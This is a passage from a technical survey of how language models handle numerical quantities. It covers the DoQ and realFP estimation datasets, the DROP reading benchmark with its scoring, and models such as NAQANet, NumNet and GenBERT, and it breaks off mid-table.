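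Elazar and colleagues also built the first large collection of numerical values for everyday things, Distributions over Quantities (DoQ). Their program searched billions of English web pages for numbers with units and converted them to standard units. It then linked each measurement to the nouns, adjectives and verbs near it. For example, a sentence about an oak barrel that holds 225 litres adds one value to the volumes recorded for oak barrels. The program skipped sentences containing words such as "not", because the measurement might not be true of the object.

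The result covers nearly 118 million combinations of a noun and a property, of which about 267,000 have more than 1,000 measurements each. Elazar and colleagues compared two objects by the medians of their values. This method scored up to 80% on the cleaned *Verb Physics* test set, against 57% for always giving the most common answer and 87% for Yang and colleagues' trained system.

They also wrote a harder test, with pairs drawn from the same category. DoQ scored 62% and Yang and colleagues' system scored 57%, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. Comparing the weights of a person and a fox is evidently much easier than ranking things of similar size, so a high score on pairs from different categories may show little more than an ability to separate large things from small ones.

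To check the values directly, annotators judged whether the order-of-magnitude range containing the median was typical. The median speed for cars was 99.7 km/h, so they saw the range 10–100 km/h. They accepted 69% of the ranges overall: 79% for length, 77% for speed, 61% for mass and 58% for price. The check is rough because the ranges were fixed. A median of 101 km/h would presumably have produced the range 100–1,000 km/h, which few people would call typical for a car.

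These annotators were in India. American annotators accepted 76% of the prices, compared with 58% for the Indian annotators. The Indian annotators said a suit could not cost between $1,000 and $10,000, but all the American annotators said it could. Typical prices therefore depend on where a person lives, and testing a model trained on English web pages against American reference values will overstate its general knowledge of prices.

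Web text also gives some plainly wrong values. DoQ gives the weight of alfalfa in tonnes, because people write about harvests more often than single plants. It lists Turkey's average temperature as 58.8°C. More data would not correct these errors, because they come from what people choose to write about.

### Predicting the amounts from a model's internal state

Zhang and colleagues used DoQ to test whether language models had learned typical amounts from their training text. In a method they call scalar probing, they gave the model a sentence about each object, such as "The dog is heavy", and trained a linear probe to predict the distribution of the object's masses, lengths or prices from the model's internal state. The data covered about 76,000 objects for mass, 245,000 for length and 212,000 for price.

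They sorted values into twelve buckets by rounding the base-10 logarithm to a whole number, so the bucket for 10 kg covers about 3.2 to 32 kg. Accuracy is the share of objects for which the probe's most probable bucket is also the most common one in DoQ.

Accuracy ignores how far off a wrong prediction is, so they also used the earth mover's distance. This measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If every dog belonged in the 10 kg bucket, a prediction of 100 kg would have a distance of one bucket and a prediction of 1,000 tonnes a distance of five, though both would get the same accuracy score.

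The table shows the results. Word2vec gives each word one fixed embedding, while ELMo and BERT embeddings also depend on the rest of the sentence. The baseline predicts the same overall distribution for every object.

| | Length, accuracy | Mass, accuracy | Price, accuracy | Length, distance | Mass, distance | Price, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24% | 15% | 24% | 0.077 | 0.076 | 0.057 |
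| Word2vec | 30% | 26% | 26% | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.063 |
| ELMo | 43% | 36% | 37% | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| BERT | 42% | 33% | 33% | 0.056 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| NumBERT | 40% | 32% | 32% | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| Stated upper bound | 57.0% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best models closed about half of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound in accuracy, and about a third of it on the other measures. ELMo did close about half of the accuracy gap for length, mass and price. But the estimate of a third is right only for length. On the earth mover's distance, the best result closed about a quarter of the gap for mass and a tenth for price.

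The accuracy bound is also too low. It comes from a system that draws a random value from each object's real distribution, which often misses the most common bucket. A probe that predicted every distribution perfectly would always choose the most common bucket and score 100%. With 100% as the bound, ELMo covers about a quarter of the gap for length and mass and less than a fifth for price. These models had learned something about scale, but less than the published comparison suggests.

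Zhang and colleagues tried to improve this with NumBERT, a new BERT trained on Wikipedia and books with every number rewritten in a form of scientific notation. For example, 314.1 became the digits 3141, a special marker and the exponent 2. The exponent gives the order of magnitude directly, so the model could link it to a nearby noun without working it out from the length of the numeral.

NumBERT chose the right bucket slightly less often than BERT, with accuracy one or two points lower. But it placed its probability closer to the right bucket overall, which made its earth mover's distance 6% to 8% smaller. The two models did about equally well on ordinary language tests, so the new notation did little harm to other abilities.

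Two further tests used reference values from outside DoQ. On the cleaned *Verb Physics* pairs, a probe that predicted a single value scored 76% with NumBERT and 71% with BERT, while looking up the medians in DoQ scored 77%. On Amazon product prices, the same kind of probe scored 27% with NumBERT and 25% with BERT. NumBERT's gains over BERT are modest, but they make it less likely that it had merely fitted the errors in DoQ. Word2vec scored 74% on the *Verb Physics* pairs, above BERT, though it was far worse at predicting distributions, so comparisons and estimates evidently measure different things.

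### Estimation questions

Scalar probing tests one amount at a time, while Fermi problems require combining several amounts into a rough answer. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced realFP, a set of 928 Fermi problems collected from websites, quizzes and olympiads, with 558 reserved for testing.

One question is how many litres of water a school uses in a week. The reference solution takes 18 litres per student per day, 516 students and 7 days, which gives 18 × 516 × 7 = 65,016 litres. The score for an answer A′ against a reference A is

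score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ |log₁₀(A′/A)|).

The correct answer, 65,016 litres, scores 1, and an answer that is too high or too low by a factor of 10 scores two thirds. An answer of 10,000 litres is 0.81 orders of magnitude too low and scores 0.73. Answers wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more score 0.

The models of 2021 did badly. After fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.21 when it answered directly, slightly less than the 0.22 for answering "1,000" to every question. When T5 had to write out its facts and calculation as a small program, it scored 0.04, which rose to 0.36 when it was given the necessary facts. T5 therefore had more trouble producing suitable facts than combining them, although 0.36 is still a low score.

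A model could also get a good score by luck. To estimate how many people are in the air over Europe, T5 multiplied 10,000 airborne people by "10 stations in Europe" and got 100,000. This scored 0.98 because the reference answer is 85,090. By contrast, T5 used the right method to estimate the number of jelly beans in a bucket, dividing the bucket's volume by a bean's, but its figures for the volumes were so far off that it answered 10 instead of about 5,583.

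Those reference answers are rough. Kalyan and colleagues say that the facts depend on the annotators' experience and on what they found online, and that each solution is only one possible approach. The airborne estimate assumes that Europe's share of the world's air passengers equals its share of the Earth's surface, and the jelly bean estimate leaves out the gaps between the beans. The scoring is lenient enough that many such errors have little effect, but it cannot make up for a reference answer that is wrong by a factor of 100.

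### Recent language models on estimation questions

In the largest recent test, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used the 529 realFP test questions that have a positive numerical answer, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2).

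The models were correct on 12% to 34% of the questions and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. Half of the reference answers lie between 10^1.8 and 10^7.6, a range of 5.8 orders of magnitude. If those answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, always guessing the same number in that range would be correct about 9% of the time, not far below the weakest model's 12%.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the typical model switched from one to the other at around two million. Imprecise knowledge explains this pattern better than a compressed sense of scale does. Someone who is unsure of an answer does well to guess nearer the middle, and errors in the reference answers would produce the same pattern. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction to the models' estimates, it pulled them further towards the middle, whereas correcting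 a compressed scale would spread them out.

Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, because the model made much the same error each time. Different models also tended to make the same errors on the same questions. This could be because they were trained on similar text or because the questions were badly posed.

In a separate trial, five models listed the factors and a calculator multiplied them. The share of answers off by more than 100-fold rose from 51.5% to 66.9%, so arithmetic was not the main problem. Multiplying several bad estimates can produce a worse answer than one direct guess.

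The main test probably understates what the models could do, because they had to give the final answer before their reasoning. Fortuna and Bertalanič also turned off the models' extended reasoning and did not test the leading commercial models. Their results are good evidence of how well smaller models make quick estimates, but only weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

They also looked for errors in the reference answers by finding questions on which the models agreed with each other but differed from the reference answer by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. This flagged 29 of the 529 questions. Most were badly posed, and the models were right in the four cases where the researchers could check the value independently. Removing all 29 lowered the median error only from 1.86 to 1.78 orders of magnitude, so label noise explains little of the poor performance. The check would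 miss wrong reference answers on questions where the models disagreed with each other.

The ranges that language models give for an answer can also be too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 500 questions with power-of-ten answers from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. The models had to give a range that should contain the answer with a stated probability. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time.

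GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence and only 64% when it was asked for 99%. Ranges based on the probabilities it assigned to different powers of ten were much better, containing the answer 85% and 90% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained information about the model's uncertainty that its written ranges did not reflect.

### Measured objects, prices and durations

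Physical measurement gives better reference values than web text or estimates. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, filled five containers with marbles, M&Ms and quarters, counted the contents three times and took the median. This gave 15 questions, such as how many marbles fill a one-cup measuring cup. They scored each estimate by dividing its absolute error by the true count.

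When the median of 30 answers was used as each model's estimate, the average error was 0.49 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 1.00 for GPT-4. The median guess of a group of people had an error of 0.57. With only 15 questions, the difference between Llama and the people is well within the margin of error.

This score penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. Guessing zero for every container gives an error of 1, the same as GPT-4's, while guesses ten times too high give an error of 9. GPT-4's result is therefore poor, but it doesn't show how far off its typical guess was. A logarithmic score would have penalized overestimates and underestimates equally.

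*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) compared the probabilities that models and people gave to different prices for an item. It concluded that the models knew enough about prices to recognise exaggeration as people do, but did not apply that knowledge in the same way. Human judgements are a suitable reference because whether a price sounds exaggerated depends on what people expect to pay.

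Tests with video show a related problem. *QuantiPhy* (2025) contains over 3,300 questions about the size, speed or acceleration of objects in videos. Each question gives one quantity and asks for another to be worked out from it. Leading models relied heavily on what they had learned about typical objects, even when the question gave a value that contradicted it. *PhysQuantAgent* (2026) tests estimates of mass from videos of real objects that the researchers had weighed. It found current models unreliable, but their estimates improved when the researchers added cues about an object's scale and internal structure to the images.

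Typical amounts can also mislead models about duration. Garikaparthi (2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*) asked models from four families how long they would take to complete 68 tasks. Their estimates were four to seven times too high, often several minutes for work that took seconds. The estimates would have been reasonable for a person, and training text describes how long people take. When the harder-sounding of two tasks was actually quicker, GPT-5 identified the longer task only 18% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

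## How DROP is built, scored and answered

Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced DROP, short for "discrete reasoning over paragraphs". Discrete reasoning here means operations such as adding, counting and sorting. Each passage supplies the numbers, so a model doesn't need to already know how many legs an ant has or how much a dog weighs. It has to find the right numbers in about 200 words of text and combine or compare them.

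DROP's main purpose was to test reading. To say who threw the longest touchdown pass, a system has to find every touchdown pass in a match report, and requiring simple arithmetic was a way to force this thorough reading. DROP was not designed to measure whether a model knows how large a number is, so its scores are limited evidence of that knowledge.

### Passages and crowd workers

Dua and colleagues searched Wikipedia for passages that recount a sequence of events and contain many numbers. History articles and summaries of American football games fit these criteria best. The researchers also included other passages with at least twenty numbers, which brought the total to about 7,000.

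Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote DROP's questions. Each job paid $5 and required at least twelve questions, with answers, about any of five passages. An answer could be a number, a date, or one or more spans of text copied from the passage or the question. Workers could give a number only if the question named a unit, as in "How many yards did Brady run?"

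A reading model called BiDAF answered each question as workers wrote it, and they could submit only questions that it got wrong. BiDAF answers by copying a span from the passage, so it fails whenever the correct answer doesn't appear there. Workers could therefore easily meet the requirement by asking for a sum or a count. In the finished training set, 45% of the questions have answers that can't be copied from the passage. The rule didn't make every question hard, since BiDAF itself answered about a quarter of the test questions correctly after training on DROP.

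The project cost about $60,000 and produced 96,567 questions. Dua and colleagues divided them at random into 77,409 for training, 9,536 for development and 9,622 for testing. They kept all the questions about one passage in the same set, so a model never trains on a test passage, though it trains on thousands of questions about other football games with much the same vocabulary and range of distances.

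At least two more workers answered each development and test question. They marked 0.7% of the questions as invalid, and Dua and colleagues removed those. To measure how well the workers agreed, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases in which two people agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.74 overall, 0.81 for numbers, 0.65 for dates and 0.62 for spans. If chance alone would produce 10% agreement, a kappa of 0.81 means that workers agreed on about 83% of the numbers. Agreement on spans was probably lower in part because two people can copy different words for the same answer, such as "Kasay" and "John Kasay".

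### Types of question

Dua and colleagues sorted 350 questions by hand according to the operations each one needs. The shares in the table add up to 126% because some questions need more than one operation. With a sample of this size, the largest shares could be off by about five percentage points.

| Type | Share | Example, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | How far above its estimate did a painting sell? |
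| Selection | 19.4% | Which of two men helped to produce a musical? |
| Comparison | 18.2% | Did Charles travel first to Castile or to Barcelona? |
| Count | 16.5% | Which kicker kicked the most field goals? (also needs sorting) |
| Addition | 11.7% | What was the date one day after 2 March 1992? |
| Sort | 11.7% | Same example as for counting |
| Set of spans | 6.0% | Name the three villages where people were killed |
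| Coreference resolution (working out whom "he" refers to) | 3.7% | How long after his marriage did James Douglas succeed to a title? |
| Other arithmetic | 3.2% | How many of 60,000 adherents remained after a fall of 75%? |
| Other | 6.8% | What does AFR stand for? |

The musical and AFR questions need no numbers. The kicker question comes with four field goal distances, of 43, 39, 44 and 42 yards, but none is needed to answer it. John Kasay kicked three of the field goals and Matt Prater kicked one, so the answer is Kasay.

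The painting question is typical of subtraction. The passage says that a 1981 painting sold for $16.3 million, well above its high estimate of $12 million. The question is how many more dollars it sold for than the estimate. A reader has to identify the sale price, match the estimate in the question to the one in the passage, and recognise that "how many more" calls for subtraction:

16,300,000 − 12,000,000 = 4,300,000.

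BiDAF answered "$16.3 million", which is the right number to start from but leaves out the subtraction.

In one example of a counting question, a passage about the population of Skopje lists 338,358 Macedonians, 14,298 Serbs, 8,595 Turks, 7,585 Bosniaks and 2,557 Vlachs. The question is how many ethnicities had fewer than 10,000 people. Although the answer is only a small count, the reader has to compare the size of each figure with 10,000 to find it. The last three are smaller, so the answer is 3.

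### Exact match and F1

DROP has two scores. Before calculating either, the scoring code puts the model's answer and the reference answer into a standard form, through steps that Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* article on DROP describes. The code splits the text at spaces and hyphens, strips punctuation, rewrites numerals as decimals and removes articles such as "the". The answer "47-yard" becomes two words, "47.0" and "yard". The code does not convert number words, so "six" fails to match "6". (The article also reports faults in these steps, which badly distorted some later scores.)

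Exact match is 1 if the two standard forms are the same and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

DROP adds one rule to the usual F1: a wrong number reduces the score to zero, even if other words match. Ran, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *NumNet*, quote a passage with field goals of 31, 36, 22, 47 and 49 yards. The question is what the second-longest field goal was, and the reference answer is "47-yard". Four possible answers would score as follows:

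| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | Ordinary F1 | DROP F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47-yard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 47 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| the 47-yard field goal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 49-yard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Neither score gives credit for a near miss, so an answer of 48 yards gets the same zero as an answer of 4,800 yards.

The rule about wrong numbers is also looser than it sounds, because an answer passes DROP's number check if it shares at least one number with the reference. The code for this check also appears, unused, in *tatqa_metric.py*, the scoring script for a later set of financial questions. BiDAF answered "2 March 1992" to a question whose answer was 3 March 1992. The year matches, so the answer passes and gets an F1 of 0.67. This has little effect on overall scores, because only 1.6% of the development answers are dates.

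If an answer has several spans, the code pairs the model's spans with the reference spans and averages the scores. Naming two of the three villages correctly would earn 0.67. If workers gave different answers to the same question, the code scores the model against each and keeps the highest score. EvalScope's *DROP* page shows a question about who scored the first touchdown of a game. Either Chaz Schilens or JaMarcus Russell counts as correct, because one worker named the receiver and another named the quarterback who threw the pass.

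### Human and model scores in 2019

To measure human performance, Dua and colleagues answered 560 test questions themselves. They scored 94.09% on exact match and 96.42 on F1, using the same code and reference answers as for the models. Earlier studies often held back one crowd worker's answer and marked it against the others, which Dua and colleagues say underestimates people relative to models. But they had designed the test, so theirs are expert scores, and an ordinary reader might do worse. Because of the sample size, the exact-match score is also uncertain by about two points either way.

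The table gives test scores for people and the 2019 models. QANet is another reading model that copies spans, and NAQANet is a version that Dua and colleagues extended to handle numbers. The semantic parser turns a question into a small program and runs it on a table extracted from the passage.

| System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answers | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| QANet, passage only | 0.14 | 2.26 |
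| QANet, question only | 4.18 | 8.59 |
| Best semantic parser | 8.98 | 11.45 |
| BiDAF | 24.75 | 27.49 |
| QANet | 25.50 | 28.36 |
| BERT | 29.45 | 32.70 |
| NAQANet | 44.07 | 47.01 |
| People | 94.09 | 96.42 |

The abstract of *DROP* (2019) in the conference proceedings gives 38.4 for the best baseline and 51 for NAQANet. Ran and colleagues use the figures in the table.

The baselines in the first three rows were too weak to show that DROP has few biases for a model to exploit, which is what Dua and colleagues hoped the low scores meant. The question-only model could answer only with words from the question, so it could guess between "Castile" and "Barcelona" but could not answer "2", the most common answer to questions beginning "How many". The most-common-answers baseline gave three spans at once, such as "quarter", "end" and "October" for questions beginning "When", so it couldn't score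 more than a third on a question with a single answer. A fairer baseline would answer every "How many" question with the most common number.

BERT's low score on DROP is partly due to the answer format. BERT had scored 84.7% on SQuAD, an earlier set of questions whose answers are all spans, and Dua and colleagues took its fall of more than 50 points as a sign that DROP was hard. But BERT could only copy spans, so it had no way to answer nearly half of DROP's questions. On development questions with a single span as the answer, BERT scored 70.1 on F1, ahead of NAQANet's 64.6, but on questions with a number as the answer it scored 14.8 to NAQANet's 44.2.

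Numbers are the answer to 62% of the development questions. Weighted by how common each type of answer is, NAQANet's scores are about 18 points higher than BERT's on numbers and about 2 points lower on everything else. Its lead therefore comes entirely from its ability to produce numbers that are not in the passage.

### How NAQANet produces an answer

NAQANet processes the passage and question with QANet's layers, which produce an internal state for each word. It can then answer in four ways.

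The first is to copy a span from the passage. The network gives each word a probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. It can copy a span from the question in the same way, which suits questions that name two options.

To answer with a count, the network uses a summary of the whole passage to choose a number from 0 to 9. It treats these numbers as ten separate labels and doesn't go through the items, adding one for each. This method can't produce a count of 10 or more.

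For addition and subtraction, a program first extracts all the numbers from the passage. The network then gives each one a plus, a minus or a zero. If hᵢ is the network's internal state for the i-th number, the probabilities of the three signs are

pᵢ = softmax(FFN(hᵢ)),

where FFN is a small two-layer network and softmax converts its three outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. With sᵢ equal to +1, −1 or 0, and nᵢ the value of the i-th number, the answer is

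s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + … + sₖnₖ.

The network gives each number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero, and ordinary code calculates the sum. A passage might mention field goals of 22 and 48 yards and a score of 17 points. To find how much longer the second field goal was, the network should give 48 a plus, 22 a minus and 17 a zero, and the code then returns 26.

Another output assigns a probability to each of the four ways of answering. NAQANet picks the most probable way and then takes the best answer of that type.

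The signs produced by far the largest gain. QANet alone had an F1 score of 28.36. Adding only question spans left the score almost unchanged at 28.18, while adding only counts raised it to 32.75 and only signs to 42.96. With all three, it reached 47.01.

### Training without worked solutions

The training data give only the final answer, with no indication of how to reach it. Dua and colleagues therefore had a program search for every route to the correct answer, and trained the network to raise the total probability of those routes. For a question with the answer a, the training objective is to maximise

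log Σ p(t) · p(r | t), summed over every route r that gives a,

where t is the type of answer that the route r uses. For signs, p(r | t) is the product of the probabilities of the individual signs.

Each number can have three signs, so a passage with twenty numbers allows about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) combinations. Dua and colleagues kept the search manageable by looking only for sums and differences of two numbers. The network therefore usually had no correct expression to learn from when a question asked for the total length of three field goals.

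A model can reach the right answer by the wrong method. Ran and colleagues quote a passage in which a kicker, Ryan Longwell, makes field goals of 26, 22 and 19 yards. The question is how much longer his longest was than his second-longest. The correct method is subtraction, 26 − 22 = 4, but choosing the count "4" gives the same answer, and the training objective rewards both. The model has to learn from many other questions that counting doesn't work for this type.

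Dua and colleagues examined this problem in their semantic parser, which they trained in a similar way. In a sample of 60 questions, the search found a program that matched the question's meaning for only 8. This figure doesn't apply to NAQANet, whose signed sums are simpler than the parser's programs, but it shows how often a correct answer can come from incorrect reasoning.

### Choosing signs without knowing sizes

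In NAQANet, the network chooses the numbers and a calculator does the arithmetic, so the arithmetic is never wrong. A correct answer therefore does not necessarily show that the network has any information about how large the numbers are.

*Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a passage says that Superbowl XXXI took place in 1997 and Superbowl XXXVII in 2003, and the question is how many years later the second one took place. The network can put a plus on the year next to "XXXVII" and a minus on the year next to "XXXI", and the calculator returns 6. Someone who saw the passage with both years blacked out could choose the same signs. The paper makes the same point about counting, since the network only has to choose the correct label out of ten.

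NAQANet's errors fit this account. In one passage, the Battle of Vienna in 1683 marks the start of the 15-year Great Turkish War, and the question is when the war ended. NAQANet answered 1668, which is 1683 − 15. It found the right two numbers but gave 15 the wrong sign, and nothing in the model rejects an end date earlier than the start date.

In another passage, 25 of a commander's 150 men were sick, and the question is how many were not. NAQANet answered 145 instead of 125. The passage spells the number as "Twenty-five", so the model probably split it at the hyphen and subtracted only the five.

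Ran and colleagues built an improved version, NAQANet+, and their tests of it give stronger evidence. The original could use only whole numbers, so it could not have used the painting's price of $16.3 million. NAQANet+ could also use decimals, and it had the number 100 available in every passage, so that it could answer questions such as what percentage of people were not American. It got 66.9% of the questions with numerical answers exactly right, compared with 45.8% without decimals and 52.5% without the extra 100 and the expressions this allowed. Both changes raised the score by giving the calculator more expressions to work with, without adding any representation of size or order to the network.

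NAQANet could still use a number's size when choosing its sign, because the internal state for each number includes information from the numeral itself. If the question is how many years separated two games, its wording doesn't indicate which year should get the plus sign, so the network needs either the relative size of the years or some other cue. Order of mention can be such a cue. History passages tend to mention earlier events first, so putting the plus sign on the second year would often work.

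The argument also depends on the calculator. Without one, a generative model has to produce the digits of the result itself, which is harder to do from context alone, though column subtraction would still be enough.

### Questions that need ordering

Other DROP questions do depend on which number is larger. Inspect Evals' *DROP* page has a match report in which the first quarter includes an 11-yard touchdown run and a 49-yard field goal. The question is how long the longest scoring play of that quarter was. A model has to ignore the 85-yard punt return in the second quarter and then choose 49 over 11. It can't avoid that comparison by choosing plus and minus signs from the surrounding words, although it might be able to use other cues.

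Wallace and colleagues used keywords to find questions of this kind in the development set. They found 704 comparisons and 861 superlatives, together 16% of the set. The table gives NAQANet's scores for the main groups.

| Type | Example | Questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two options | Which country is a bigger exporter, Brazil or Uruguay? | 477 | 89.0 |
| Other comparison | Which player had a touchdown longer than 20 yards? | 227 | 49.8 |
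| Superlative, number as answer | How many yards was the shortest field goal? | 475 | 69.2 |
| Superlative, span as answer | Who kicked the longest field goal? | 380 | 66.3 |
| All development questions | | 9,536 | 49.2 |

Keywords probably miss some questions. The question about Longwell's field goals needs ordering as well as subtraction, because the model must work out which of 26, 22 and 19 are the two largest before subtracting. NAQANet+ subtracted 19 from 26 and answered 7. The Skopje question also needs ordering, because the model must compare each population with 10,000. NAQANet answered 2 instead of 3.

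In the hand-sorted sample, comparison and sorting together account for at most 30% of questions. *OPERA* (2022), a paper on a later DROP model, assigns more than 85% of the training questions to addition, subtraction or copying a span, and the rest to all other operations, including finding the largest or smallest item. By these counts, most of a DROP score comes from questions that a model could answer without putting numbers in order.

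Wallace and colleagues conclude from the scores in the table that NAQANet had learned to compare numbers, even though no part of it was built to do so. *Question Directed Graph Attention Network for Numerical Reasoning over Text* (2020) criticises NAQANet for neglecting the relative size of numbers. Both can be right if the network learned some comparisons from its training questions without a dedicated mechanism. Its score of 69.2 on superlative questions with number answers supports this, because picking at random from three or four field goals would score much lower. But most distances in football reports are whole numbers under 100, so the network could have learned only the order of a few dozen common numerals.

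The 89.0 on comparisons of two options is less convincing than it looks, because random guessing would score about 50 and Ran and colleagues found that the correct answer was often the option named first. They trace this to crowd workers, who often wrote a new question by replacing only the wrong option in the previous one. For example, after asking whether there were more Germans or English, a worker would ask about Germans or Irish, so "Germans" was first and correct both times.

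Ran and colleagues had workers rewrite the comparison questions in the development set, swapping the order of any options. NAQANet+ answered 69.1% of the new set exactly right when its training data also included swapped versions, and 65.3% when it did not. One of its mistakes was about a town where 10.1% of residents were under 18 and 56.2% were between 18 and 24. NAQANet+ named the under-18s both when asked which group was larger and when asked which was smaller.

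Their own model, NumNet, adds a graph in which every number is a point and arrows link larger numbers to smaller ones. It got 74.5% of the rewritten comparison questions exactly right when the arrows showed the order, and 69.9% when the graph linked all the numbers but left out their order. On questions with numerical answers, including the order raised the score only from 67.8% to 69.7%. This suggests that knowing the order matters more for comparisons than for most of DROP's arithmetic. But ordinary code works out the order before the network starts, just as a calculator does NAQANet's sums, so NumNet's correct comparisons are not evidence that the network itself learned the sizes of numbers.

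## DROP scores from 2019 to the present, and the errors in them

NumNet, which uses a graph linking larger numbers to smaller ones, scored an F1 of 67.97 on DROP's test set in 2019. That was 21 points above NAQANet, but the graph contributed less than 4 of those. The other 17 came from fixes that Ran and colleagues had already made to NAQANet to create NAQANet+, such as support for decimals.

Other specialised models raised the best public score to about 85 by 2021. General language models have since passed them, and their scores have levelled off at around 90. At that level, many of the remaining errors are in DROP's reference answers rather than the models' answers.

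### How NumNet uses its graph

In NumNet's graph, a number that appears twice has two points, because two mentions of 22 may refer to different field goals. NumNet updates the internal state of each number using the states of the numbers linked to it:

mᵢ = (1/|Nᵢ|) Σⱼ αⱼ Wᵣ vⱼ

vᵢ′ = ReLU(W vᵢ + mᵢ + b)

Here vⱼ is the state of the j-th number, Nᵢ is the set of numbers linked to the i-th, and αⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how relevant the j-th number is. The matrix Wᵣ depends on whether the link means "greater than" or "less than or equal to", and on whether the numbers come from the question or the passage. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

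After one update, the state for a 47-yard field goal can reflect that one other field goal was longer and three were shorter. Further updates let the network combine several comparisons. Ran and colleagues normally used three updates, although two worked best for comparison questions, and the gains became unstable with four or more.

NumNet's graph contains only numbers that appear in the text. One passage gives the share of a county's population in each five-year age group, and the question is whether more people were 40 and older or 19 and younger. Answering it requires adding up the shares for each range and comparing the totals, but those totals are not in the graph, and NumNet chose the wrong answer. In a sample of its predictions, NumNet answered about 76% of sorting and comparison questions correctly. Of those it missed, 19% needed a number that the text did not state, and 26% had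 answers that consisted of several separate spans, which NumNet could not produce.

### Training GenBERT on generated arithmetic

NumNet and NAQANet leave the final sum to a calculator that runs at the end and can only return a number. Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) point out in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models* that this rules out questions like "Who threw 45 total yards for touchdowns?" To answer that question, a system has to add up each player's yards before it can find the right name.

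Their model, GenBERT, writes numerical answers one digit at a time and has to do the arithmetic itself. It did badly when trained only on DROP, so they generated two kinds of extra training examples. One million were bare calculations, such as 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21, or instructions to pick the largest of several numbers or count the days between two dates. Another 2.5 million were questions about short artificial passages. In one passage, a commander recruits 1,949 Polish families in Spain and a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families there. The question is how many more Japanese families than Polish ones were recruited, and the answer is 47.

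The table shows F1 on DROP's development set after each type of extra training.

| Extra training | All questions | Number as answer | Single span as answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 42.3 | 67.3 |
| Calculations | 68.2 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| Passages | 67.8 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| Both | 72.3 | 75.2 | 74.5 |

*Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) notes that the generated passages covered the same two subjects as DROP, football and history, with similar vocabulary, the same operations and similar ranges of numbers. GenBERT may therefore have improved partly by getting used to DROP's wording. But the bare calculations contained no football or history, and they raised the score by 19 points on their own, though Geva and colleagues chose the operations with DROP in mind, including words such as "longest" and "shortest".

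GenBERT also got more than 96% of the generated test questions right. The calculations in that test used different whole numbers from those in training, all between 0 and 20,000, so GenBERT had learned procedures that worked on new numbers. These could still be digit rules such as column subtraction. A version that used BERT's ordinary tokens instead of individual digits never learned to do the calculations.

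The procedures did not generalize well. On three sets of school word problems that GenBERT had not trained on, it answered between 22% and 28% correctly, and it failed completely on problems with more than three numbers. Geva and colleagues also examined 100 of its errors on DROP. In 43, the question required either no numerical skill or one that the generated examples didn't cover, such as sorting. Another 23 were near misses, such as a span that was too long or a number with only some of the right digits.

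### NeRd's programs

NeRd, the model in Chen, Liang and colleagues' *Neural Symbolic Reader*, uses one network to read the passage and another to write a short program whose output is the answer. To find how much longer a 48-yard field goal was than a 22-yard one, the program would apply the DIFF operation to the two distances.

NeRd can put one operation inside another, so it can subtract one total from another. This avoids NumNet's problem with the age groups, at least in principle. Researchers can also read the program to see which numbers NeRd used and what it did with them. But as with NAQANet's signs, a correct program does not show that the network has any information about the numbers' sizes.

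DROP's training data contain no programs, so Chen and colleagues had to find some that produced the right answers. According to *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (2021), the programs they found covered 93.2% of the training questions. As in NAQANet's training, some of these programs reach the right answer only by accident. Chen and colleagues dealt with this using hard expectation-maximization, which trains the network on the program to which it currently assigns the highest probability, rather than on all of them. This may favour the correct program, but it can also reinforce an early mistake.

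### What raised the scores

*Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2021) collects test scores from DROP's public leaderboard. The table also includes NumNet's score from Ran and colleagues. NumNet+ is a later version of NumNet, and MTMSN and TASE are also specialised models.

| System | Language model inside it | How it calculates a number | Exact match | F1 |
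|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumNet | None | Counts, or signs and a calculator | 64.56 | 67.97 |
| GenBERT | BERT-Base | Writes the digits itself | 68.60 | 72.35 |
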